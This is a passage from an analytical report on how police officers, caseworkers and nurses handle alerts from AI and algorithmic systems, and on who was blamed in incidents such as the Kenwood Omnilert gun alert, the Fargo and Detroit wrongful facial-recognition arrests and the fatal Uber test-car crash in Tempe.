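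Operators' trust in the system also depended on luck. One South Wales operator whose van had produced no correct alerts grew frustrated and trusted the system less, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests that same day. The force later raised its threshold to 0.59 and improved its custody photographs, which should reduce false alerts more than asking operators to pay closer attention would.

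London's operators, by contrast, waited ten hours for a single alert at the second Stratford test. They acted on it at once and stopped the wrong person. Fussey and colleagues suggest that operators are inclined to act on a rare alert because it relieves their boredom. One case can't establish this, but it does show that having fewer alerts doesn't guarantee that operators will handle them well.

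### Dutch police who reject doubtful photographs

Traffic police in the Netherlands use a camera system called MONOcam to catch drivers holding a phone. An officer sets up the camera on a bridge and sits in a van with a laptop, where the software lists photographs that may show an offence. The officer accepts or rejects each one, and a second officer checks the accepted ones. The driver receives a fine only if both agree.

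For *Values? Camera? Action!* (2024), a researcher spent over 120 hours observing officers from 10 of the 11 teams. Almost all the officers used some version of the phrase "when in doubt, throw it out". They felt responsible for fining only drivers who were certainly guilty.

Their standards nevertheless varied. Some officers were strict, while others accepted photographs in which the supposed phone could have been a pen. An experienced officer thought one picture clearly showed an offence because of the driver's posture and gaze, but his newer colleague could see less than a whole finger, and they deleted it. Only one officer in each team had formal training, and the others learned from that person. The officers were cautious because they felt a strong sense of responsibility, but they still had no shared standard for what counted as a phone.

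When in doubt, officers rejected the photograph, the reverse of the default in London. One reason is that they didn't have to decide before someone walked away. Another is that a driver can object to an unfair fine, but nobody will discover that an officer let a guilty driver off, because the software deletes rejected photographs. An officer who cared only about staying out of trouble would therefore also reject doubtful photographs.

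Some behaviour is easier to explain by a sense of duty. A few officers sent ambiguous photographs to the second officer just to discuss them and agree on a standard, although deleting them would have been quicker and safer.

The same people could be careful about one part of the alert and careless about another. The software also reads number plates, nearly always correctly. One officer told the researcher that he usually checked the plates before finishing, then realised that he hadn't checked any others that day. "That really makes you lazy," he said. He went through the list and found no mistakes.

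### Answering to the driver

Dutch drivers have a right to see the evidence against them. The police had planned an online portal for this, but it did not open until March 2023. To protect privacy, only the two officers who had handled a fine could open the photograph, so drivers who wanted to see it ended up asking those officers.

One officer emailed a photograph to a police station in another province, where a colleague checked the driver's identity and showed him the photograph. Another officer thought he had no power to do this. He described photographs over the telephone and told dissatisfied drivers to lodge a formal objection, which could take a year. Some people left the fine unpaid while they waited and fell into debt as it grew. This clearly upset the officer.

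Both officers seem to have felt answerable to the driver, although neither was responsible for the missing portal. Only the first found a way to help. Feeling responsible led him to take the photograph out of the secure system, which created a smaller problem than the one it solved.

The researcher had chosen a system that the police had designed with particular care. The officers knew they were being studied, but not all of them were guarded. One showed the researcher a photograph on his phone that he had taken of the laptop screen because his colleagues were pulling faces at the camera. The police later changed the software so that photographs of innocent drivers disappear after three seconds.

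Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) studied other staff in the same national force, who assess reports of online fraud. In 45 hours of observation and 12 interviews, they found that the staff valued software that organised information for them but ignored its recommendations on what to decide, relying instead on their professional judgement, whether or not it was better.

By contrast, Fest and colleagues found that the force's data professionals, who work on such systems, made discretionary choices and understood the public values at stake, but often played down or distanced themselves from their responsibility. Their design choices can each affect thousands of alerts, many more than the officer in the van, who decides on one at a time. If these studies are typical, the people with more influence over the alerts may feel less responsible for them.

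### Queensland officers who want to see the driver

For *Camera or cop*, Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 police officers in Queensland, Australia, about drivers who use phones. The telephone interviews took place in 2021 and 2022 and lasted up to an hour. These officers stop drivers themselves and do not review alerts from the state's AI cameras, so they were comparing their own work with a system they knew as outsiders.

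Several officers said that they were not allowed to let drivers off with a warning, because the force treats phone use as a life-or-death offence. Some still used their own judgement, for instance when a driver was looking at a map in a traffic jam. One officer said he tended not to give a ticket if he wasn't sure.

Before issuing a ticket, officers asked whether there was an emergency. One driver claimed that his mother-in-law had just died. The officer asked for her name and the hospital, and the driver gave up and accepted the ticket. Several officers pointed out that a camera can't ask about emergencies. A driver caught by a camera who has a good reason has to explain it after the fine arrives.

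An officer at the roadside gets only a glimpse of a driver's phone, and one officer wanted cameras in police cars so that officers could "view and review". The person who checks an AI camera's photograph can study it for as long as she likes but can't speak to the driver. The two could feel equally responsible for avoiding an unfair fine, even though they lack different information.

The officers mostly explained their decisions by the need to prevent crashes. One resented the suggestion that tickets were meant to raise money and said he wanted his wife and child to be safe on the road. Another saw body cameras as a protection, because the footage could show a court that the officers had stayed calm while the driver was rude.

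Such answers show how officers want to be understood, but the researchers did not watch them issue tickets. The Queensland Police Service also supplied the list of officers to contact. An officer who sometimes issues a doubtful ticket has little reason to say so in an interview that the police service helped arrange.

### Caseworkers who see the score last

Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings at which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced software that scores children from 1 to 20 on their risk of being removed from home within two years. Children who scored 20 had a 35% chance of removal, compared with less than 5% for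 those who scored below 9, so a high score works much like an alert.

The county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Those teams first had to discuss the report and reach a view, then look at the score and take it into account. No score required a particular decision. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report.

When the score agreed with them, caseworkers accepted it without question. They had to decide whether to investigate, and they found scores in the middle of little use for that. One called 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen also displayed the percentage of children with that score who were later removed, which might have helped, but nobody discussed it.

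When the score contradicted the operators' judgment, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They said that the software gave too much weight to a family's history or to factors such as alcohol, and had no information about the current situation. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the worrying events were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

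Some of these explanations were correct. The software did not use anything in the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. But caseworkers also wrongly attributed some scores to the parents' criminal records, which the software did not use either, and this mistake largely went unnoticed.

High scores changed only two decisions. In one case, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse, although a caseworker was unsure about the child's cuts. After seeing a score of 16, one member urged the others to take that uncertainty seriously. In the other, a team had set aside a report of sexual abuse because another case about the child was already open. The score was 20, and one caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable." The team contacted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation.

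### Giving reasons to colleagues

The meetings fit Tetlock's prediction that people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. The county had a good reason to show the score last, since this made caseworkers form their own view first. But it also meant that they saw the score when they already had a view to defend, in front of colleagues who had just agreed with them.

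The two changed decisions suggest that a score can help in such a group by giving someone with a doubt a reason to raise it, and perhaps by making this feel less like criticising the others. The transcripts cannot show how many caseworkers had doubts and kept quiet.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate when scores were higher, and found no significant association. The estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a score ten points higher could go with anything from 63% lower to 79% higher odds of an investigation. The result also doesn't simply measure whether caseworkers obeyed the score, because teams judging the same risk as the software should have tended to agree with it even if nobody looked at the score. The two may have been assessing different things, since the software predicted removal over two years while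 the teams decided whether the report needed a response now.

The study did not establish which judgements were better. *Better Together?* (2025) provides some evidence that human involvement can help. In this field experiment, hundreds of American social workers used a child-protection algorithm in real time, and human oversight improved both efficiency and equity. A caseworker who departs from a score may be using information that the software lacks, though she may also be protecting her first opinion.

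Experience seems to affect how readily people depart from an algorithm's score. At a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the software arrived. A newcomer may have less knowledge to weigh against the score. She may also expect colleagues to accept "the score was high" as an excuse from her more readily than "I had a feeling about this family".

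### Nurses who pass an alert to a doctor

The police officers and caseworkers could act on an alert themselves or recommend a decision, but a nurse who receives a sepsis warning often has to persuade a doctor to act. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this in a 2020 report on Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Specialist nurses monitored the system and telephoned emergency department doctors about high-risk patients, and the doctors decided on the diagnosis and treatment.

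The nurse's formal role was only to pass on information, but she also had to judge when to interrupt a busy doctor, often one she didn't know, and how to raise the warning without seeming to question the doctor's competence. Elish and Watkins argue that the system depended on this work, although its designers had hardly planned for it.

When the nurse hands a case to the doctor, it can become unclear who is accountable for a delay. The nurse has done her formal duty once she has called, but she may still feel responsible if the doctor does nothing and the patient gets worse. The doctor has the authority to treat the patient but may see the warning as the nurse's concern, particularly if neither of them can say what triggered it. Requiring the doctor to record a decision after the call would make the transfer clearer, but it would also add a task during an emergency.

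Nurses and doctors can also value the same alert differently. In a 2019 study at a hospital in Philadelphia, Jennifer Ginestra and colleagues surveyed staff within six hours of alerts from a machine-learning system for sepsis. Of those who replied, 42% of nurses but only 16% of doctors and other prescribers found the alert helpful, and 30% of nurses and 9% of prescribers said it had changed the patient's care. Half of the nurses and most of the prescribers did not reply, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The survey measured whether staff found the alerts useful, not how answerable they felt for responding to them.

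False alerts make these calls harder to justify. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on patients in Michigan. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis. At that rate, a nurse who telephoned about every alert would be wrong about seven times for each time she was right. The doctor might soon stop paying close attention to the nurse's calls as well as to the alerts.

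The clearest field evidence of alert fatigue comes from simpler software. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The clinicians may have felt less responsible for repeated reminders, or may have sensibly ignored those they had already considered. A repeated alert is particularly ambiguous after a change of shift, because the incoming nurse can't tell whether her colleague examined the patient and found nothing wrong or never looked.

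### Outcomes, records and supervisors

The questions differed between studies, so any comparison of what operators felt answerable for is partly guesswork. The table gives the most plausible reading of each study.

| Operators | What they tended to do when unsure | What they seemed to feel answerable for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| London police | Try to stop the person | A suspect who might get away | Their actions |
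| Dutch traffic police | Reject the photograph | A driver who might receive an unfair fine | Their actions and remarks |
| Queensland police | Give no ticket | Preventing crashes and treating drivers fairly | Interviews |
| Colorado caseworkers | Keep their first decision | Having reasons that colleagues would accept | Recorded meetings |
| Duke nurses | Judge when and how to call | The patient, and the doctor's reaction | Elish and Watkins' study |

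Most of these operators seem to have cared about outcomes, but they differed in which mistake they treated as worse. London officers acted as if losing a suspect was the worst mistake, and Dutch officers as if fining an innocent driver was. Officers in both groups could be conscientious, yet the same doubt led the London officers to act and the Dutch officers to do nothing. Knowing that an operator feels accountable is therefore not enough to predict how she will respond to a doubtful alert.

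The operators mentioned records less often than outcomes. The Queensland officer welcomed his body camera, while the Dutch system erased all evidence of one kind of mistake. Few operators seem to have talked about how their decisions would look in a log, but logs may still have affected them, since someone who clicks through a form every day may adapt to it without mentioning it.

Supervisors' influence is even harder to observe. An officer who knows what her sergeant wants can act on it without saying so, and a researcher in the van may mistake this for her own judgement. The influence was visible in one meeting in Colorado, where caseworkers had decided not to investigate, then worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score".

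## Records of incidents and who was blamed

Researchers who watch operators at work mostly see routine work. When an alert leads to serious harm, inspectors, journalists and lawyers reconstruct who knew what, sometimes to the minute, and the people involved have to explain themselves in public. But lawsuits give only one side's account, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations in the two most recent cases below.

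### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting with teammates for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches security-camera footage for guns, flagged him, and police arrived 19 minutes later with guns drawn.

Under the county's procedure, nobody should have called them. Omnilert's own monitoring staff first review what the software flags and forward some of it to the school system, as Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains. The school system's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, which ends the matter. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community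 Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

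Officers handcuffed and searched Allen. The lawsuit alleges that they did the same to three of his teammates. Nobody had a gun.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, she had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had cleared the school grounds. The investigators found that someone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation.

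It is unclear from the Banner's account whether she tried to reach the safety staff before or after she contacted the officer. If she tried the safety staff first, she had begun to follow the procedure, under which administrators are expected to deal directly with head office. The students' lawyers allege on their web page about the case (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert*) that she sent the officer a screenshot without verifying that the alert was still active.

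### Who could call off the police

Several people could have prevented the armed response, but each controlled only part of it.

| Who | What they had to go on | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | The flagged images | The alert, before it reached the schools |
| School safety officials and the police representative | The same images | The school system's own call to the police |
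| Principal | The video, and a cancellation she says she missed | Her own report |
| School resource officer | The principal's report and, allegedly, a screenshot | The call to the precinct |
| Precinct | The resource officer's call | Sending officers |
| Officers at the scene | The report, and what they could see | Drawing guns, handcuffing and searching |

The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching the police through official channels, but school staff could still contact them in other ways. In the facial recognition test in Romford, street officers could likewise stop somebody whose match their colleagues had rejected. At Kenwood, though, nobody had to disagree with the reviewers, because the principal could set off a police response without knowing about their decision.

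WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Yet a police department representative had helped to cancel this alert, and 10 of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the police. The department therefore had the information it needed, but the officers who went to the school evidently did not have it or did not act on it.

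The principal's position is unusual because she had little formal responsibility for the alert. The procedure left the decision to the safety staff, who decided correctly. But a principal who ignored a picture of a possible gun at her own school would expect to be questioned about it long afterward. A message sent "for awareness" gave her a reason to worry but no authority to settle the matter. She probably felt strongly accountable, and that feeling may have contributed to the harm because she did not know that her colleagues had already checked the alert.

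### How much the alert was worth

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun, but the county's experience suggested a much lower one. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If the two figures describe the same alerts, fewer than four in every 10,000 flagged objects required notifying the police (0.04 × 0.01).

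In their lawsuit, the students call more than 99% of the alerts false positives. The Inspector General's finding was narrower, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The share of alerts that were correct was therefore probably higher than 1% if a correct alert is one for anything resembling a gun, but not if it is one that gave a reason to send armed officers.

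A principal could still defend reporting an alert that is probably wrong. If failing to report a real gun is 200 times as bad as calling the police over a false alarm, reporting makes sense whenever the chance of a real gun exceeds about 0.5%. But three people had examined this alert and rejected it, and anyone who knew that should have considered a real gun much less likely still. An armed response to a group of teenagers is also a serious harm in itself. Allen's grandfather told the Banner that, a month later, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had handcuffed him.

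### Everyone's part had worked

Each organisation defended its own role. The schools superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to examine. Police said the officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. Both statements appear in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. According to the lawsuit, Omnilert said the process had "functioned as intended".

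These statements could all be accurate, since the safety staff canceled the alert and the officers received a report of a weapon. The failure was in communication between the staff and the officers, for which no single employee was accountable. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and training school executives and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original training had taken place because the school system supplied no attendance records.

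Body-camera footage shows the officers at the scene gathering around the picture after the search. Several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a gun, as the reviewers had before any officer left the precinct. The lawsuit alleges that one officer told the students "AI is not the best" and that another muttered "stupid AI cameras", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. If so, the officers blamed the software for an encounter in which they themselves had drawn the guns, though they may also have been trying to reassure frightened teenagers.

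The lawsuit also alleges that the principal later texted other administrators "It was a bag of chips", followed by laughing emojis. Even if she did, the message would not show how accountable she felt, because people joke when they are relieved or embarrassed as well as when they don't care.

Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, emphasised in the week after the incident that the principal had "independently contacted" the officer. On 17 November 2026, the students filed a lawsuit that blames a much wider group, naming Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order to stop the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert said that it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their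 families had experienced.

### A match that led to six months in jail

The people at Kenwood had minutes to decide. In Fargo, North Dakota, investigators had much longer, and still charged the wrong woman.

Police were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from a bank. Facial recognition software belonging to police in neighbouring West Fargo identified a "potential suspect with similar features" to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026), a Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with her driving licence photo and social media accounts, and she became a suspect.

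Officers in Tennessee arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. She couldn't pay the $100,000 bail and spent nearly six months in jail before a court dismissed the case on Christmas Eve. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that she told ABC News she had lost her home and car as a result.

The detective's comparison tested very little. Software that searches a large collection of faces returns those most similar to the picture, so an innocent person it selects will probably look like the suspect. Comparing more photographs of that person with the same video mostly confirms the resemblance. Evidence of where Lipps was at the time of the thefts would have been a far better test, but her lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota then.

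Other people could have caught the mistake, but Fargo's investigators wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent the pictures to the state intelligence centre, which normally handles such searches. Prosecutors also reviewed the case, but they could not have known that a check was missing unless they asked or somebody told them.

The police chief, Dave Zibolski, initially said his department had made no mistakes, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. On 24 March 2026 he acknowledged several. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that he called the case "a big training issue", had found no malicious or intentional conduct, and thought the internal review might not lead to discipline. He banned his detectives from using West Fargo's software and promised training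 for the whole department. He also said Fargo police could have resolved the matter sooner if the county jail had told them Lipps was there.

This explanation was generous to the detective and may have been fair, since someone who never learned how such searches go wrong is less blameworthy than someone who ignores a warning. It also suited the department, because blaming a lack of training left open who should have provided it. The lawyers described the same conduct as an officer's "shortcut for basic investigation". Public explanations have come mainly from the city and the chief, who has since retired, so it is hard to tell how accountable the detective felt.

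In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million. The city denies all her allegations and in November asked a federal judge to dismiss the case permanently.

### Two earlier arrests in Detroit

Detroit police had made a similar mistake in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches. The software had matched a poor image from a shop's security camera with an old driving licence photograph. Police then showed Williams's picture in a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the footage but not seen the theft. She picked him out, and officers obtained a warrant.

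Williams told *The New York Times* that during his police interview he held the camera image beside his face, and that one detective said to another, "I guess the computer got it wrong." The remark does not mention the people who had arranged the line-up and applied for the warrant. However, the quote is Williams's recollection, and the detective may only have been admitting that they had the wrong man.

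The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly followed one. The line-up rule matters because a witness may well pick the software's best lookalike from among several strangers, giving police two apparent pieces of evidence that rest on the same resemblance. The settlement also required training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

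In 2023, before that settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking after another false match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and she pointed out in her lawsuit that nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. Police leaders defended the software and came "down hard on a detective" over the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

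In August 2025, a federal judge dismissed Woodruff's claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Michigan Public, 2025). The judge still found the arrest and detention troubling "for many reasons." An officer's superiors can therefore publicly criticize her over a wrongful arrest without a court holding her liable to the person arrested.

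### A test driver who had no useful warning

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take control if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design delayed any braking for a second. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. At about 39 miles per hour, the car travelled roughly 3.5 metres in that time.

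Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been monitoring the system's display. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television show, and her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to it while checking work messages on another device.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising drivers poorly and lacking measures against automation complacency. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

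A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Unlike the other people in this report, Vasquez had to notice danger without an alert. A nurse who receives a sepsis warning at least knows which patient to examine. Vasquez had to stay ready through long stretches when the car drove itself competently, and the system's only warning came too late to help.

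### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish argued that when an automated system fails, a nearby person who had only limited control over it can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse. Early accounts emphasised their errors, although the panel had given them misleading information.

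The idea applies only when blame falls mainly on someone close to the event and that person had too little control to justify that blame. Each case needs both tests, because the only person blamed may still deserve some of the blame.

| Case | Person close to the event | What that person could have done | Who faced legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Principal | Confirm the alert with safety staff first | Vendor, county, school board, individual officials |
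| Lipps | Detective | Investigate where the suspect had been | City and detective |
| Woodruff | Officer who prepared the warrant | Look for evidence beyond the match and line-up | Police department and the officer; a judge dismissed the claim against the officer |
| Tempe | Vasquez | Watch the road | Vasquez, whom the state prosecuted; Uber settled with Herzberg's family |

Vasquez fits the first part best, because the state prosecuted only her after an investigation that had criticised Uber at length. She fits the second part less well, because she had no control over the software or staffing but could have looked at the road. It was misleading to blame only her, even if she deserved some of the blame. The NTSB's finding about complacency also makes her share of the blame harder to judge, because Uber had given her a task that people do badly and had then removed the colleague who might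 have helped.

In Woodruff's case, police leaders protected the software's reputation by directing criticism at the detective, much as Elish would predict. But the detective chose how to use the match. Better software would have made a flawed line-up less likely to matter, but the flaw would still be a human mistake, and calling the detective a crumple zone would excuse the detective too much.

At Kenwood, both the superintendent and the vendor defended the system by saying that it had worked as intended, but the lawsuit pursued the organisations as well as individuals. The principal had no control over the software but full control over her own call to the officer, so she had more control than Elish's typical operator. She lacked information, partly because of how messages were laid out on a phone.

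Fargo is the clearest counterexample, because the chief attributed the detective's conduct to a lack of knowledge and his department changed its rules. Lipps, who had no control over the investigation, suffered the worst consequences of the mistake.

Sometimes there is no operator to blame because the system sent no alert for anyone to act on. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's system was running but sent no alert before the shooting. An injured student sued Omnilert and the company that had installed the system, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. He alleges a defective design, a failure to warn about the system's limits and careless camera placement. Omnilert has said that the gunman was too far from the cameras.

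The kind of proceeding also influences who is blamed. Prosecutors need a defendant whose conduct meets the definition of a crime, which is usually easier to show for one inattentive driver than for a company with many departments. People who sue want compensation or a change of policy, and both usually have to come from an organisation. American plaintiffs still often name individual officers, because under federal civil rights law a city is not liable merely for employing someone who broke the law. The officers named seldom pay the compensation. In a 2014 study of American police forces, Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases.

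Four cases are too few to show how common moral crumple zones are. But they suggest asking separately who was blamed and what that person could have done, because a department can unfairly blame an officer for bad software, or the software for an officer's carelessness.

### Distress after harm

Even an operator who never appears in court may suffer for a long time. Nobody seems to have studied this among people who acted on AI alerts, so the best evidence comes from medicine and the railways.

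In 2007, Amy Waterman and colleagues published a survey of 3,171 doctors in the United States and Canada. After an error, 61% had become more anxious about future errors, 44% had lost confidence and 42% had trouble sleeping. About a third of those who had experienced only near misses also reported more stress. Only one in ten thought that health-care organisations supported them adequately after errors. The doctors reported their own past reactions, so these figures don't show how many would have received a diagnosis, or how much of the anxiety came from the error rather than the inquiry that followed.

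Train drivers are a useful comparison because they can hardly ever prevent a person from jumping onto the track. In a 1992 study, Richard Farmer and colleagues examined 76 London Underground drivers after such incidents. In interviews a month later, about one in six had post-traumatic stress disorder, and about two in five had other conditions, such as depression or phobias. Their distress resembles agent-regret more than guilt, because almost nothing they chose to do contributed to what happened.

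An operator who stops the wrong person falls between these groups, because she made a choice but may have had little chance of making a better one. Her employer could use the alert logs to show her this, but might still have to arrange counselling and time away from the screen. After the Kenwood incident, the school system promised counselling for the staff and students affected.

Researchers often call such workers "second victims", a term that the doctor Albert Wu introduced in 2000. In a 2019 article in the *BMJ*, relatives of patients who had died from medical errors asked the profession to abandon the term because it could obscure who was responsible and suggest that errors happen to staff. They objected to the term more than to supporting the staff involved. A detective who learns that he jailed an innocent woman may need help, but he still owes her an explanation.

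### The incidents nobody hears about

All these cases became public because someone was visibly harmed. If the principal had noticed the cancellation, the Kenwood alert would have been a successful override, in which three people looked at a picture and correctly decided that it showed no gun. Baltimore County's schools had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and almost none of them made the news.

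This makes it risky to judge operators by well-known failures. Suppose a school system receives 5,000 alerts, of which 50 involve real guns. Its staff correctly cancel 4,940 of the false alerts and mistakenly act on the other ten. They act on 45 of the real ones and wrongly cancel five. Their decisions are correct in 4,985 cases, or 99.7%. If two of the 15 mistakes end in a wrongful armed stop and a shooting, the public will hear only about those two human failures.

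Because of the same selection, wrongly dismissed alerts are rarely discovered. Wrongful arrests after facial recognition can also go uncounted, because people can't object to a false match they don't know about. ACLU of Georgia counts 14 known cases in the United States and says that, in the latest one, police hid their reliance on the technology from the court. This count is a minimum, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches police have made.

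Records of who was blamed are also selective. Lawsuits and prosecutions are public, but when a manager warns a nurse, moves a guard to another shift or declines to renew a contract, there is usually no record that outsiders can see. The public cases therefore probably overstate how often organisations face consequences compared with their staff, and moral crumple zones could be more common in workplaces than in courtrooms.

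Aviation deals with part of this problem through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers confidentially report unsafe events, including those that caused no harm, and a prompt report can protect them from some penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for alerts could collect reports of near misses from operators who would otherwise keep quiet. Operators cannot report mistakes they never noticed, so employers would also need to re-examine a random sample of the alerts that everyone dismissed.
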